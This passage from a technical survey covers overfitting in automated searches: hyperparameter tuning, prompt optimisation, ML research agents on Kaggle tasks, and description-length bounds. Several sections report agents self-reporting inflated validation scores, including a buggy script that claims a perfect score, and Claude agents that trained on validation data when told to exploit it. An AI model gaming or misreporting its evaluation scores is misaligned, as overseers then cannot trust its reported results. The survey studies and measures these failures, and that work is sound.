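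Overtuning is different from the generalisation gap. A leader with a validation error of 20% and a true error of 32% has a gap of 12 points, but if no earlier leader had a lower true error, there is no overtuning, because continuing the search did not make the result worse. The user can still use the setting but shouldn't rely on the 20%.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, about 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10% had it above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the true error at any stage, because the relative measure divides by that improvement and becomes unreliable when it is close to zero. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half their runs.

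One of the collections varied the conditions systematically, so the researchers could look for causes of overtuning in 14,400 runs of random search, each trying 500 settings. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by 47%. The weakest scoring method trained on 80% of the data and scored on the other 20%. The strongest was repeated five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, scores on each part after training on the other four, and then repeats the process with new divisions. Five repeats cut the odds by 38% compared with the single split. Longer searches overtuned more often, though the effect levelled off.

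Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, overtuned slightly more often than random search but by smaller amounts, so adaptive search is not always worse in practice. Schneider and colleagues suggest one possible explanation is that Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores, which may smooth out some of the noise. A language model that reads a list of scores doesn't explicitly fit such a model, so the finding may not apply to LLM searches.

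### What a second set fixes, and what it costs

GEPA uses its selection set both to draw parents and to choose the winner. A stricter design scores candidates on one set during the search and saves another for the final choice. In the ten-topic example, the assembled prompt scored 91% on the tickets that shaped it, but it would average 60% on 50 new ones, because luck from the search doesn't carry over to examples the search never used. A company that compared the prompt with the seed on those new tickets would find no difference.

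However, scores on the new set also vary by chance. If the company runs all 20 equally good prompts on it and picks the best, the expected winning score is again 73%, compared with 66% if it runs only a shortlist of three. To get an unbiased score, the company needs a test set that it did not use to choose the prompt.

Examples reserved for the final choice also can't be used for anything else. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Lévesque, who tuned support vector machines, a type of classifier, on 118 datasets and found that using a separate selection set made the final models worse. The earlier example suggests why. With 100 tickets, the prompt with 65% accuracy beats its 19 rivals about 23% of the time if the company compares them on all 100, but only about 16% of the time on a reserved 50. Reserving tickets helps only when the distortion the search causes in its own scores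 does more harm than choosing from a smaller sample.

### Agents that write machine-learning code

The website Kaggle runs machine-learning competitions in which entrants train a model on labelled data and submit predictions for test data whose labels they can't see. The benchmark MLE-bench turns 75 past competitions into tasks for AI agents and counts how often an agent's entry would have won a medal. These tasks are useful for studying selection bias because an agent can try many programs in a day and can't see the test scores.

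In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on 22 of the competitions using AIRA-dojo, a framework they built. The artifact is a script that trains a model. Each script computes its own five-fold cross-validation score on the labelled data, and a language model extracts that score from the script's output. The search then submits the script with the highest score. Each run had 24 hours and one GPU.

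One of the agents was AIDE, an earlier system that always rewrites its best script so far. Toledo and colleagues plotted the medal rate implied by AIDE's validation scores beside the rate it achieved on the test data. The implied rate rose throughout the 24 hours, while the test rate levelled off and fell slightly.

To find out where the loss occurred, the researchers let agents use the test scores, which would be cheating in a real competition. When the test scores both guided the search and chose the final script, the medal rate rose by 9.4 points for an agent using Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to less promising scripts. It rose by 12.4 points for an evolutionary agent, 15 points for a greedy agent, and 16.6 points for AIDE, another greedy agent.

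They then let validation scores guide the search as usual and used test scores only for the final choice. This alone raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points, closing the entire gap for the tree-search and evolutionary agents and more than 60% of it for the greedy ones. So most of the loss came at the last step, when the agents had already produced scripts that would have won more medals but submitted others.

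No legitimate method could probably recover all of the 9 to 13 points. An oracle that picks the highest test score benefits from luck on the test set, just as an ordinary search benefits from luck on the validation set. If 20 prompts all had a true accuracy of 60% and the test set had 50 tickets, the oracle's pick would score about 73% on the test set, while a prompt chosen by validation score would average 60%. How much of the medal gain is luck depends on the size of each competition's test set and on how close the scripts score to a medal threshold.

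Toledo and colleagues also tried taking the three scripts with the best validation scores and counting whichever did best on the test data, which raised performance by a further 10%. This suggests that the validation scores identified good scripts but were too imprecise to separate the top few. However, a user who can submit only one script still has to choose among the three.

Longer runs made the problem worse. In a repeat with 90-hour runs, the tree-search agent improved until about 50 hours and then declined. A greedy agent with the same set of rewriting prompts peaked at a medal rate of about 53% before it also declined. Validation scores kept rising during these declines. Toledo and colleagues described this as overfitting and considered it a basic limit on how long such agents can usefully run.

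### AIRA2's fixed hidden splits

A partly overlapping team at Meta came to a different conclusion the following year. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that no longer scores its own work. Under the new procedure, called Hidden Consistent Evaluation, the system randomly splits each competition's labelled data once, before a search begins, and uses that split to evaluate every script in every run.

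| Split | Share of labelled data | What the agent sees | What the split is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | the data and labels | training models |
| Search | 10% | each script's score, no labels | choosing which scripts to build on |
| Selection | 10% | nothing | choosing the script to submit |

An agent writes and debugs a script on the training split, then hands it in. A central program runs the script in a separate container, scores its predictions on the search split and returns only the score. Scripts with better scores are more likely to become parents of new ones. When time runs out, the system submits the script with the highest score on the selection split, which has not influenced the search. The competition's own test data provide the final result.

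The researchers tested the system on 30 Kaggle competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. Eight agents worked in parallel, each with its own GPU, and all used Gemini 3.0 Pro. The main measure is percentile rank, the share of other leaderboard entries that the agent's entry would have beaten. To isolate the effect of the scoring procedure, the researchers also ran the system without it, so the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, as in the earlier work.

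| Average percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

These numbers come from the paper's main results table. The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours. The table's figures are better to use because the scores behind them are visible, but the conclusion is the same with either set. Each average has a standard error of about four points, so a difference of 15 points or more is unlikely to be chance.

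The team also compared AIRA2 with an oracle that picks the script with the best test score. The oracle was about 4 percentile points ahead at 24 hours and slightly less than 4 at 72 hours. This gap is not directly comparable with the 9 to 13 points in the earlier work, because those are based on medal rates in a different set of competitions. The oracle again benefits from luck on the test data, so a better selection rule could probably recover less than 4 points.

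### Noise or memorisation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy and inconsistent scoring caused the declines in earlier work, and that the agents had not memorised their validation data. Test performance rose throughout the 72-hour search even for scripts chosen on the search split, and choosing on the untouched selection split made only a marginal difference. If the search had been fitting itself to the search split, scripts chosen on that split would have done worse and worse on the test data, and scripts chosen on the selection split would have done clearly better.

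The results for individual competitions support the first observation. Between 24 and 72 hours, AIRA2's average percentile rank rose in 24 of the 30 competitions and stayed at 100 in four. It fell by about 2 points in each of the other two, which could easily be chance with three runs per competition. The searches were also large, using eight chips for 72 hours, or 576 chip-hours, over six times as many as in the 90-hour runs that had declined.

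The marginal difference between the two splits also means that the separate selection set contributed little of the 15 to 20 points. Most of the gain must have come from the other parts of the procedure, several of which changed together. The central program computed the scores, the agents could no longer see the labels behind them, and every script was scored on the same examples. The experiment compares all of these changes with none of them, so it doesn't show which one mattered. It would have helped to test a version in which the central program scored each script on a new random split, and another in which agents scored themselves on a fixed split.

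Results from hyperparameter tuning give some reason to doubt that the changing splits are the main cause. Schneider and colleagues examined runs in which every setting got a new random split. Across all scoring methods, the new splits raised the odds of overtuning by about 4%. In runs that used a single 80/20 split and measured how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, they lowered the odds by 23%, and the final models were better. A fixed program made the splits and computed the scores in the tuning runs, whereas the agents did both in AIRA2's comparison version, so self-reporting is the more likely cause.

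A simple calculation supports this. A steady decline in the winner's quality is easier to explain if a few scores are badly wrong than if every score carries the same amount of random error. With equal random error, a higher score is still weak evidence of a better script, so the noise slows the search but shouldn't by itself make the winner steadily worse. Suppose instead that one script in a hundred reports a perfect score because of a bug, as one agent's script did in a case that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe. A search that tries 100 scripts has a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a search that tries 300 has a 95% chance. Once one appears, the search ranks it above every correctly scored script.

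The timing in the table also fits this explanation. The version without the new procedure was already 16.5 points behind after three hours, when overfitting that builds up slowly would have had little time to develop. Its performance did not fall much afterwards either. Between 24 and 72 hours, its percentile rank fell by half a point and its medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. The agents had mostly stopped improving over this period, although the paper describes degradation.

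The argument against memorisation is weaker for Toledo and colleagues' earlier agents. AIRA2 hides the labels of the search split, so its agents could hardly have memorised them. The earlier agents had all the labelled data in their workspace and could have tuned their scripts to it in ways that a single returned score doesn't allow, so the absence of memorisation in AIRA2 doesn't show that there was none in their case.

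Access to the data can lead to overfitting when an agent sets out to exploit it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight datasets. In the main runs, the agents had no access to the validation examples and received only feedback on each model. A fresh agent that never used the validation set could reproduce most of their gains. The researchers then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. The access and the instruction changed together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The earlier Kaggle agents were not given such an extreme instruction.

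Rescoring the old scripts with a central program could show why their scores were too high. If the scores fell sharply on the same data the agents had used, the cause would be faulty or lucky self-reporting. If they fell only on new data, the cause would be that the scripts were fitted to the old data.

Newer benchmarks follow AIRA2 in not letting agents control the scoring. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks. They can submit as often as they like and see only validation scores. Whenever a submission takes the lead on validation, the benchmark also scores it on a hidden test. The models' average hidden-test results kept improving throughout the 24 hours, but results within a single run can still get worse. When Claude Fable 5.1 worked on speeding up text generation on ordinary processors, one new validation leader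 did worse on the hidden test than the submission it replaced, which is overtuning in Schneider and colleagues' sense.

Bespoke Labs also compares each model's average validation result $V$ with its average hidden-test result $T$, using the relative gap $(V - T)/\max(|V|, |T|)$. It warns that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) measure the absolute difference between the improvement on validation data and the improvement on test data for 18 research tasks. Like Hu and Tang's comparison with the seed, this allows for one set being harder than the other. But the absolute value doesn't show the direction of the difference, so an agent that improved more on test data than on validation data can get the same figure as one that improved less.

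FML-bench also shows that greedy search can do well when the benchmark controls the scoring. A greedy agent achieved an average normalised test improvement of 0.192, while the best of the six agents, a tree search, achieved 0.193. In Toledo and colleagues' experiment, greedy agents had lost the most to validation error. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the FML-bench result only weakly supports the view that self-reported scores caused those losses.

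Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more compute. Judging by the arithmetic of the 20 prompts, it would probably appear first in competitions with little data, where a tenth of the labels is a small sample and a long search can try many scripts on it.

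## How description length limits overfitting

Researchers have reused some machine-learning benchmarks for years with little sign of overfitting, although in theory a search that keeps consulting the same selection set can end with a winner whose gain is pure luck. One explanation is that what researchers learned from the benchmark fits into a short description. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them would score much better on the benchmark than on new data by chance. A two-step proof makes this argument precise, and an experiment with LLM agents has tested it.

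### How bad reuse can get

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a Kaggle leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose a competition scores entries on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses and discards those that score below 50%. For each label, the attacker then takes a majority vote among the remaining guesses. Each of these guesses agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their advantages.

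After 1,000 submissions, the vote scores about 61% on the leaderboard and 50% on any other labels. The best single guess out of 1,000 would reach only about 52.6%, so most of the inflation comes from combining lucky guesses. For $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the inflation grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$. The ten-topic ticket prompt in the previous section reached 91% in a similar way, by keeping whichever version of each rule happened to score highest.

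### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the original sources and following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

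Overfitting to the old test sets is only one possible cause. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be its error rates on unlimited images of the old and new kinds. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first part, the adaptivity gap, comes from fitting models to the old test set. The second, the distribution gap, arises if the new images are harder. The third, sampling error, is about one percentage point for 10,000 images.

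Researchers can separate the first two parts only by comparing a series of models. If researchers had been fitting the old test set, later models should have gained less on new images than on old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, for example, the best model led an older one by 5.4 points on the old images and by 10.6 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptivity is an unlikely cause, although their comparison would not detect an adaptivity gap that was the same for every model.

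Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each competition's test data at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and scores on the private part determine the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little sign of overfitting, and even among the top submissions the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

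Most of the exceptions had an identifiable cause. In a competition on brain recordings, the organisers split the data by person, so the two parts were different in kind. Other competitions had tiny test sets, such as 209 public and 209 private examples. Many LLM searches resemble these small competitions, so the reassuring average applies less well to those searches.

The low overfitting on Kaggle is compatible with the 9 to 13 points of medal rate that the agents in the previous section lost by submitting the wrong scripts, because medals depend on rank. As Roelofs and colleagues point out, when many entries have nearly equal scores, small random differences can move an entry many places.

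### Counting the possible winners

Start with a single artifact $h$ that someone wrote without seeing the selection set. Let $s(h)$ be its true average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\hat{s}(h)$ be its average on $n$ randomly drawn selection examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than some margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{s}(h) - s(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

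Now take a list $M$ of $|M|$ artifacts, again fixed before anyone sees the selection set. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, $2|M|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$, the risk of failure that the user accepts, and solving for the margin gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|M|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

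With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the scores on the list are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values at the same time. This margin therefore applies to any winner on the list, no matter how often the search uses the scores or how it chooses.

For 20 prompts, 50 tickets and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 26 points. The ten-topic search had ten billion possible winners, which gives a margin of 52 points. The actual excesses in those examples were 13 and 31 points, so the formula gives an upper limit rather than a prediction. The margin grows slowly with the number of possible winners, only doubling when that number became 500 million times as large.

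Picking out one of $2^k$ artifacts takes $k$ bits, so the margin grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang, describes this result as folklore that most people considered useless for machine learning, because they measured a model's description length by its parameters or its code. A network with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits to describe. With 50,000 test images, the margin would be about 1,500 percentage points, which is useless because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

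Arora and Zhang instead count the information needed to describe the model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from test-set results. "A 12-layer network with this optimiser" may be enough for such an expert. An LLM can serve as the expert, and the description is then a message of a few tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads).

Suppose the message has up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are at most $100{,}000^{33}$ such messages, so with $n = 5{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$,

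$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{33 \ln 100{,}000 + \ln 40}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.196.$$

A margin of about 20 points is too loose to be very useful. The count includes every meaningless 32-token string, even though nobody would send one.

### Limiting what the search sees

The list of possible winners can be much shorter if it is based on the feedback that the search might receive. Suppose the only feedback after each attempt is whether the new model beat the best one so far. Once the search's random choices are fixed, the sequence of yes-or-no answers determines everything it does, so there can't be more possible winners than possible sequences, however long each winner is.

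In Bertran and colleagues' version, the search stops after 50 attempts or seven improvements, whichever comes first. The first attempt always counts as an improvement. The model at the $j$-th improvement therefore depends only on where the other $j-1$ improvements fell among the remaining 49 attempts, which leaves

$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$$

possibilities. The researchers split the 5% risk of failure equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the margins are:

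| Improvement | Possible models | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The user has to set both limits before the search starts. Choosing them afterwards to get a small margin would invalidate the calculation.

#### The original Ladder

The idea comes from the Ladder, a scoring rule that Blum and Hardt designed for competitions. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set step, only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a step of one point, an entrant can improve only about 100 times, so a short list of the improved scores and when they came describes all the feedback. The worst-case error is then on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of held-out examples, and it barely grows with the number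 of submissions $k$. With an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can make the error grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

A second version sets the step automatically. If $d$ is the standard deviation of the example-by-example differences between two entries, the new one must beat the other by more than $d/\sqrt{n}$. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality with this rule, and the leaderboard barely changed, with only a few swaps in the top ten. The competition had already shown little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the rule doesn't harm honest entrants.

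The Ladder may also explain the puzzle of the reused benchmarks. People who consult a test set only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than the last are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

#### The reusable holdout

The Ladder belongs to a field called adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens when earlier results on a dataset influence the next question someone asks of it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a more general tool, Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to a training set but can query the holdout set only through the following procedure:

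1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout computes its average on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as one point plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one unit from a budget.
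5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single holdout example can influence the answers, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that answers with this property generalise even when each question depends on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

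However, the guarantee requires a lot of data. With a budget of one, answering 100 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence requires about 1.4 million holdout examples, using the theorem's constants. Testing 100 models fixed in advance would require only 415. The procedure may work with far fewer examples than the theorem requires, but the guarantee wouldn't apply.

### Testing the explanation with agents

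Human researchers can't forget what a benchmark has taught them, so it's hard to measure how much of that knowledge their final model needed. A fresh LLM agent has no memory of earlier runs. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this in their June 2026 study, which has already come up in connection with memorisation. They gave three separate roles to Claude Opus agents:

1. An explorer edits a training script, trains a model and receives its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. It can't see the validation examples.
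2. A compressor reads the explorer's records and writes down the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. Other agents check the message for gaps before the researchers fix it.
3. A reproducer receives the message, the training data and basic starter code. It builds a model without any access to the validation set or the explorer's code.

Information from the validation set can reach the reproducer only through the message, apart from anything Claude learned before the experiment. Some messages were in ordinary English, such as the name of a small pretrained model with its learning rate and batch size. For the language-modelling task, the compressor packed about 30 design choices into a dense shorthand. The results on that task held up with messages as short as 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, which left no room for settings such as the batch size.

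The researchers ran the compressor and the reproducer for every model that had set a new validation record. A reproducer counted as matching the explorer if its validation result was no more than 5% worse in relative terms.

| Task | Validation examples | Matched at 32 tokens | Margin with one-bit feedback, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | 1.2 |
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 2.1 |
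| Sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 | 2.0 |
| Image generation | 5,000 | 5 of 5 | – |
| Predicting human preferences | 5,000 | 4 of 4 | – |
| Language modelling | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 | – |

The reproducers matched at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and doubling the message length to 64 tokens gave the same total. Reproducers with an empty message did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the messages carried useful information.

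The 5% criterion is easy to meet on some tasks, though. On film reviews, explorers eventually reached about 94.3%, so a reproducer needed only 89.5% to match, and reproducers given an empty message scored 91.1%. An empty message was also enough on the census task, where reproducers needed 77.8% and scored 79.2% with it. These two tasks account for eight of the 38 matches. The gene data are better evidence, because explorers reached 74.9% and reproducers given an empty message scored 61.8%.

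#### One bit instead of a score

In a second experiment, the explorers received only the yes-or-no feedback described above. Each condition had three runs per task. On all eight tasks, their held-out performance matched or slightly exceeded that of explorers given numerical scores. The agents apparently needed feedback only on which changes helped.

The last column of the table gives the margin for the final model on the five tasks that score each answer as right or wrong. These margins are smaller than the Hoeffding margins because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an accuracy near 50%, where scores vary most. At 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a sharper inequality cuts the margin from 4.7 points to 2.5 below the measured score and 2.0 above it. Validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0 to 1.9 points, all within the margins. On some tasks, the intervals for early and late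 models don't overlap, which certifies that the later model is better.

#### Agents that tried to overfit

The explanation also implies that a short message shouldn't be able to pass on a high validation score if the score comes from quirks of the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues tested this on the runs described earlier, in which they told explorers to exploit the validation data. They also made overfitting easier on several tasks, for example by cutting the CIFAR-10 validation set to 200 images and mislabelling some of them. The explorers usually responded by training on the validation data.

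Each compressor then had 128 tokens, four times the earlier minimum. The reproducers fell short by more than 5% at all 38 checkpoints where the explorer's validation result had beaten its held-out result by more than 10%. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64, a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

The check is useful because it needs no unseen test data, but its perfect detection rate partly follows from the design. A reproducer that can't see the validation set will tend to do about equally well on validation and held-out data, so a 10% gap between the two in the explorer's results will usually produce a 5% shortfall in the reproducer's. The test also covered only blatant cheating, and a search whose validation score was two or three points above its true quality would pass.

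The experiment shows that agents' successful strategies are usually short enough to pass on in a few dozen tokens. It doesn't show that short descriptions are the only reason benchmarks last, because the ordinary runs also had large validation sets. If an explorer tried 300 unrelated models that were all 90% accurate, the luckiest would score only about 1.2 points above its true accuracy on 5,000 examples. Similarity between models also reduces overfitting, as it did for the correlated prompts discussed earlier.

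### Treating likely prompts as short

The 20-point margin for a 32-token message gave every string of tokens equal weight. A better method is to assign each prompt $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before seeing the data and to give it that share of the allowed risk, $\delta P(h)$. The shares add up to $\delta$, so the union bound still works, and each prompt gets its own margin:

$$\varepsilon(h) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

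A language model can supply the probabilities. If it assigns the 32 tokens an average probability of one in 20, as might happen with ordinary prose, the margin falls from 20 points to 10. A prompt with many words can still count as short if the model assigns it a high probability.

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied a close relative of this formula, called a PAC-Bayes bound. If $\hat{r}(h)$ is the error rate on the $n$ training examples, the true error rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no greater than

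$$\hat{r}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

The experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. For some datasets, people had written the texts. For others, a greedy search built them by adding whichever token from a vocabulary of 49,408 most improved training accuracy. The language model LLaMA-7B supplied the probabilities.

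| Dataset and prompts | Training error | Test error | Bound, all strings equal | Bound with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100, searched | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet, handwritten | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

These bounds are close enough to the test errors to be informative, which is rare for neural networks. Akinwande and colleagues also ran the greedy search on training images with some of the labels randomly changed. Training and test accuracy fell together, so the prompts weren't flexible enough to memorise the wrong labels.

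The bounds are much looser with little data. With 20 labelled images per class, the searched CIFAR-10 prompts had a test error of 13.8%, but the bound was 63.4%. Prompt searches often have no more examples than that.

#### Better guesses with a few hundred examples

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tightened the bound for small datasets by telling the language model what the prompt was for. They tested this on detecting hate speech in online comments, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 150 to 300 examples. Before calculating a prompt's probability, they gave the language model a sentence about classifying hate speech. This made relevant prompts more likely, which reduced their description length. In some runs, the search minimised the bound itself, which favours prompts that are both accurate and likely.

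| How they got the prompt | Text shown first | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | none | 20.0% | 14.5% | 198% |
| Search for a low bound | none | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88% |
| Search for accuracy | task description | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Search for a low bound | task description | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |
| Search for a low bound | text fitted to earlier good prompts | 13.3% | 10.4% | 70% |

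The search for accuracy produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics. It had the lowest training error, but its test error was higher than that of "Is this hate speech?", the prompt with the 47% bound. One would expect this if penalising unlikely prompts reduces overfitting. However, the 95% confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, as Madras and colleagues acknowledge, so the differences may be due to chance.

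The text in the last row came from a search. A bound of this kind is valid only if the error is measured on examples that the search did not use. With a few hundred examples, setting some aside for measurement leaves noticeably fewer for the search.

### Where the bounds stop helping

All these bounds assume that the models have not already seen the selection data. If a language model memorised a benchmark during training, a prompt of a few words could make it recall the answers. That prompt would score well on the benchmark but fail on new questions. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's training data are not public and may include the images they used, in which case their bounds may not formally hold.

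Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that memorisation explains their results. The explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when the messages became very short. They also banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, where the pretraining data might overlap with the validation set. They accept that none of this rules out memorisation, and that data collected after the agents' training would be a better test.

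In the compression experiment, the guarantee for a short message covers only the model that the reproducer builds from it. The explorer's original model may contain details that the message left out, and those details could be fitted to the validation set. A user who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the reproducer's model. With one-bit feedback, the margin applies directly to the explorer's own models.

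For long artifacts and few examples, the bounds give no information. If a search scored a 2,000-token harness on 50 tasks, the margin is about 1,500 points when all strings get equal weight. If a language model predicted each token with an average probability of one in three, the margin would still be about 470 points, and reducing it to 5 would take roughly 440,000 tasks. The harness can still generalise well, but the formula can't show that it does.

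One-bit feedback does better because the length of the harness no longer matters. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the margins on 50 tasks range from 24 to 47 points. GEPA's search uses far more information than one-bit feedback provides, because it relies on a separate result for every selection example. A user with 50 additional tasks would learn more by keeping them as a test set. The margin for the final winner would then be 19 points, regardless of the artifact's length or how the search found it.

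## Optimised prompts on unseen questions

Prompt searches often use only a few dozen examples, too few for the PAC-Bayes bounds in the previous section to be informative. Several groups have instead tested their winning prompts on unseen questions. On average the prompts kept part of their gain, but individual runs varied widely, and many of the test sets are so small that one or two questions can change the result.

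### Five results on one exam

In optimize_anything, Agrawal and colleagues tuned a system prompt for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on AIME questions from 2022 to 2024. The search started from one generic sentence and ended with six rules about method, such as stating every constraint before using it. Accuracy on the 2025 test questions rose from 46.67% to 60.00%. On the questions used to select the prompt, it rose from 46.67% to 57.78%, a slightly smaller gain. MIPROv2, an older optimiser that searches over instructions and worked examples, reached 51.33% on the same test.

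The 2025 exam has 30 questions, so a gain of 13.3 points is four questions. Agrawal and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each question. In a single pass, 51.33% would be 15.4 correct answers, so that figure must average several passes. Five passes, as in the original GEPA experiments, would give exactly 51.33% with 77 correct answers out of 150. Even with repeats, a prompt that happens to suit two or three of the 30 questions will score higher in every pass.

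Two other papers use the same model and exams. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) tests an optimiser called RFDPO and also lists the result from the original GEPA paper. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs GEPA alongside its own system, ReASearch.

| Search | Before | After | Change in points | Passes over the 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| optimize_anything, Agrawal and colleagues | 46.67% | 60.00% | +13.3 | not stated |
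| GEPA, original paper | 49.33% | 59.33% | +10.0 | 5 |
| GEPA, run by Li and colleagues | 46.00% | 50.67% | +4.7 | 5, for each of 3 searches |
| ReASearch, Li and colleagues | 46.00% | 52.00% | +6.0 | 5, for each of 3 searches |
| RFDPO, Mitra and Mahmud | 53.3% | 50.0% | −3.3 | 1 |

The searches had different starting prompts, proposers and budgets, so the methods can't be ranked from the table. The proposer alone can change the score a lot. With the cheaper GPT-5-nano as proposer, optimize_anything reached only 50.0%. The starting prompt matters too, since Mitra and Mahmud's scored 53.3% before any optimisation, higher than either of the optimised results from Li and colleagues.

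Chance could also explain much of the spread. In the RFDPO run, three wrong answers became right and four right answers became wrong. If each of the seven changes was equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ questions, or about 9 points. Repeated passes make the other rows steadier, but all five rows depend on the same 30 questions. Four gains out of five are decent evidence that tuning helps on this exam, but the 8.7-point lead over MIPROv2 is much weaker evidence that one optimiser is better than another.

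### Which answers changed

Mitra and Mahmud's full study covers five benchmarks and two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 rewrote each prompt up to three times. It was shown every search question and, from the second round, which selection questions the last rewrite had fixed or broken. The selection questions therefore gave less protection against overfitting than in GEPA, where the proposer is never shown them, and Mitra and Mahmud treat scores on them as tuning results.

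Of 19 searches, 17 returned an edited prompt. Ten of those were for subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The other seven were for AIME, IFBench, a legal task about hearsay evidence, and PUPA, a task about removing personal details from requests.

| Edited prompts | Number | Tuning gain in points | Test gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
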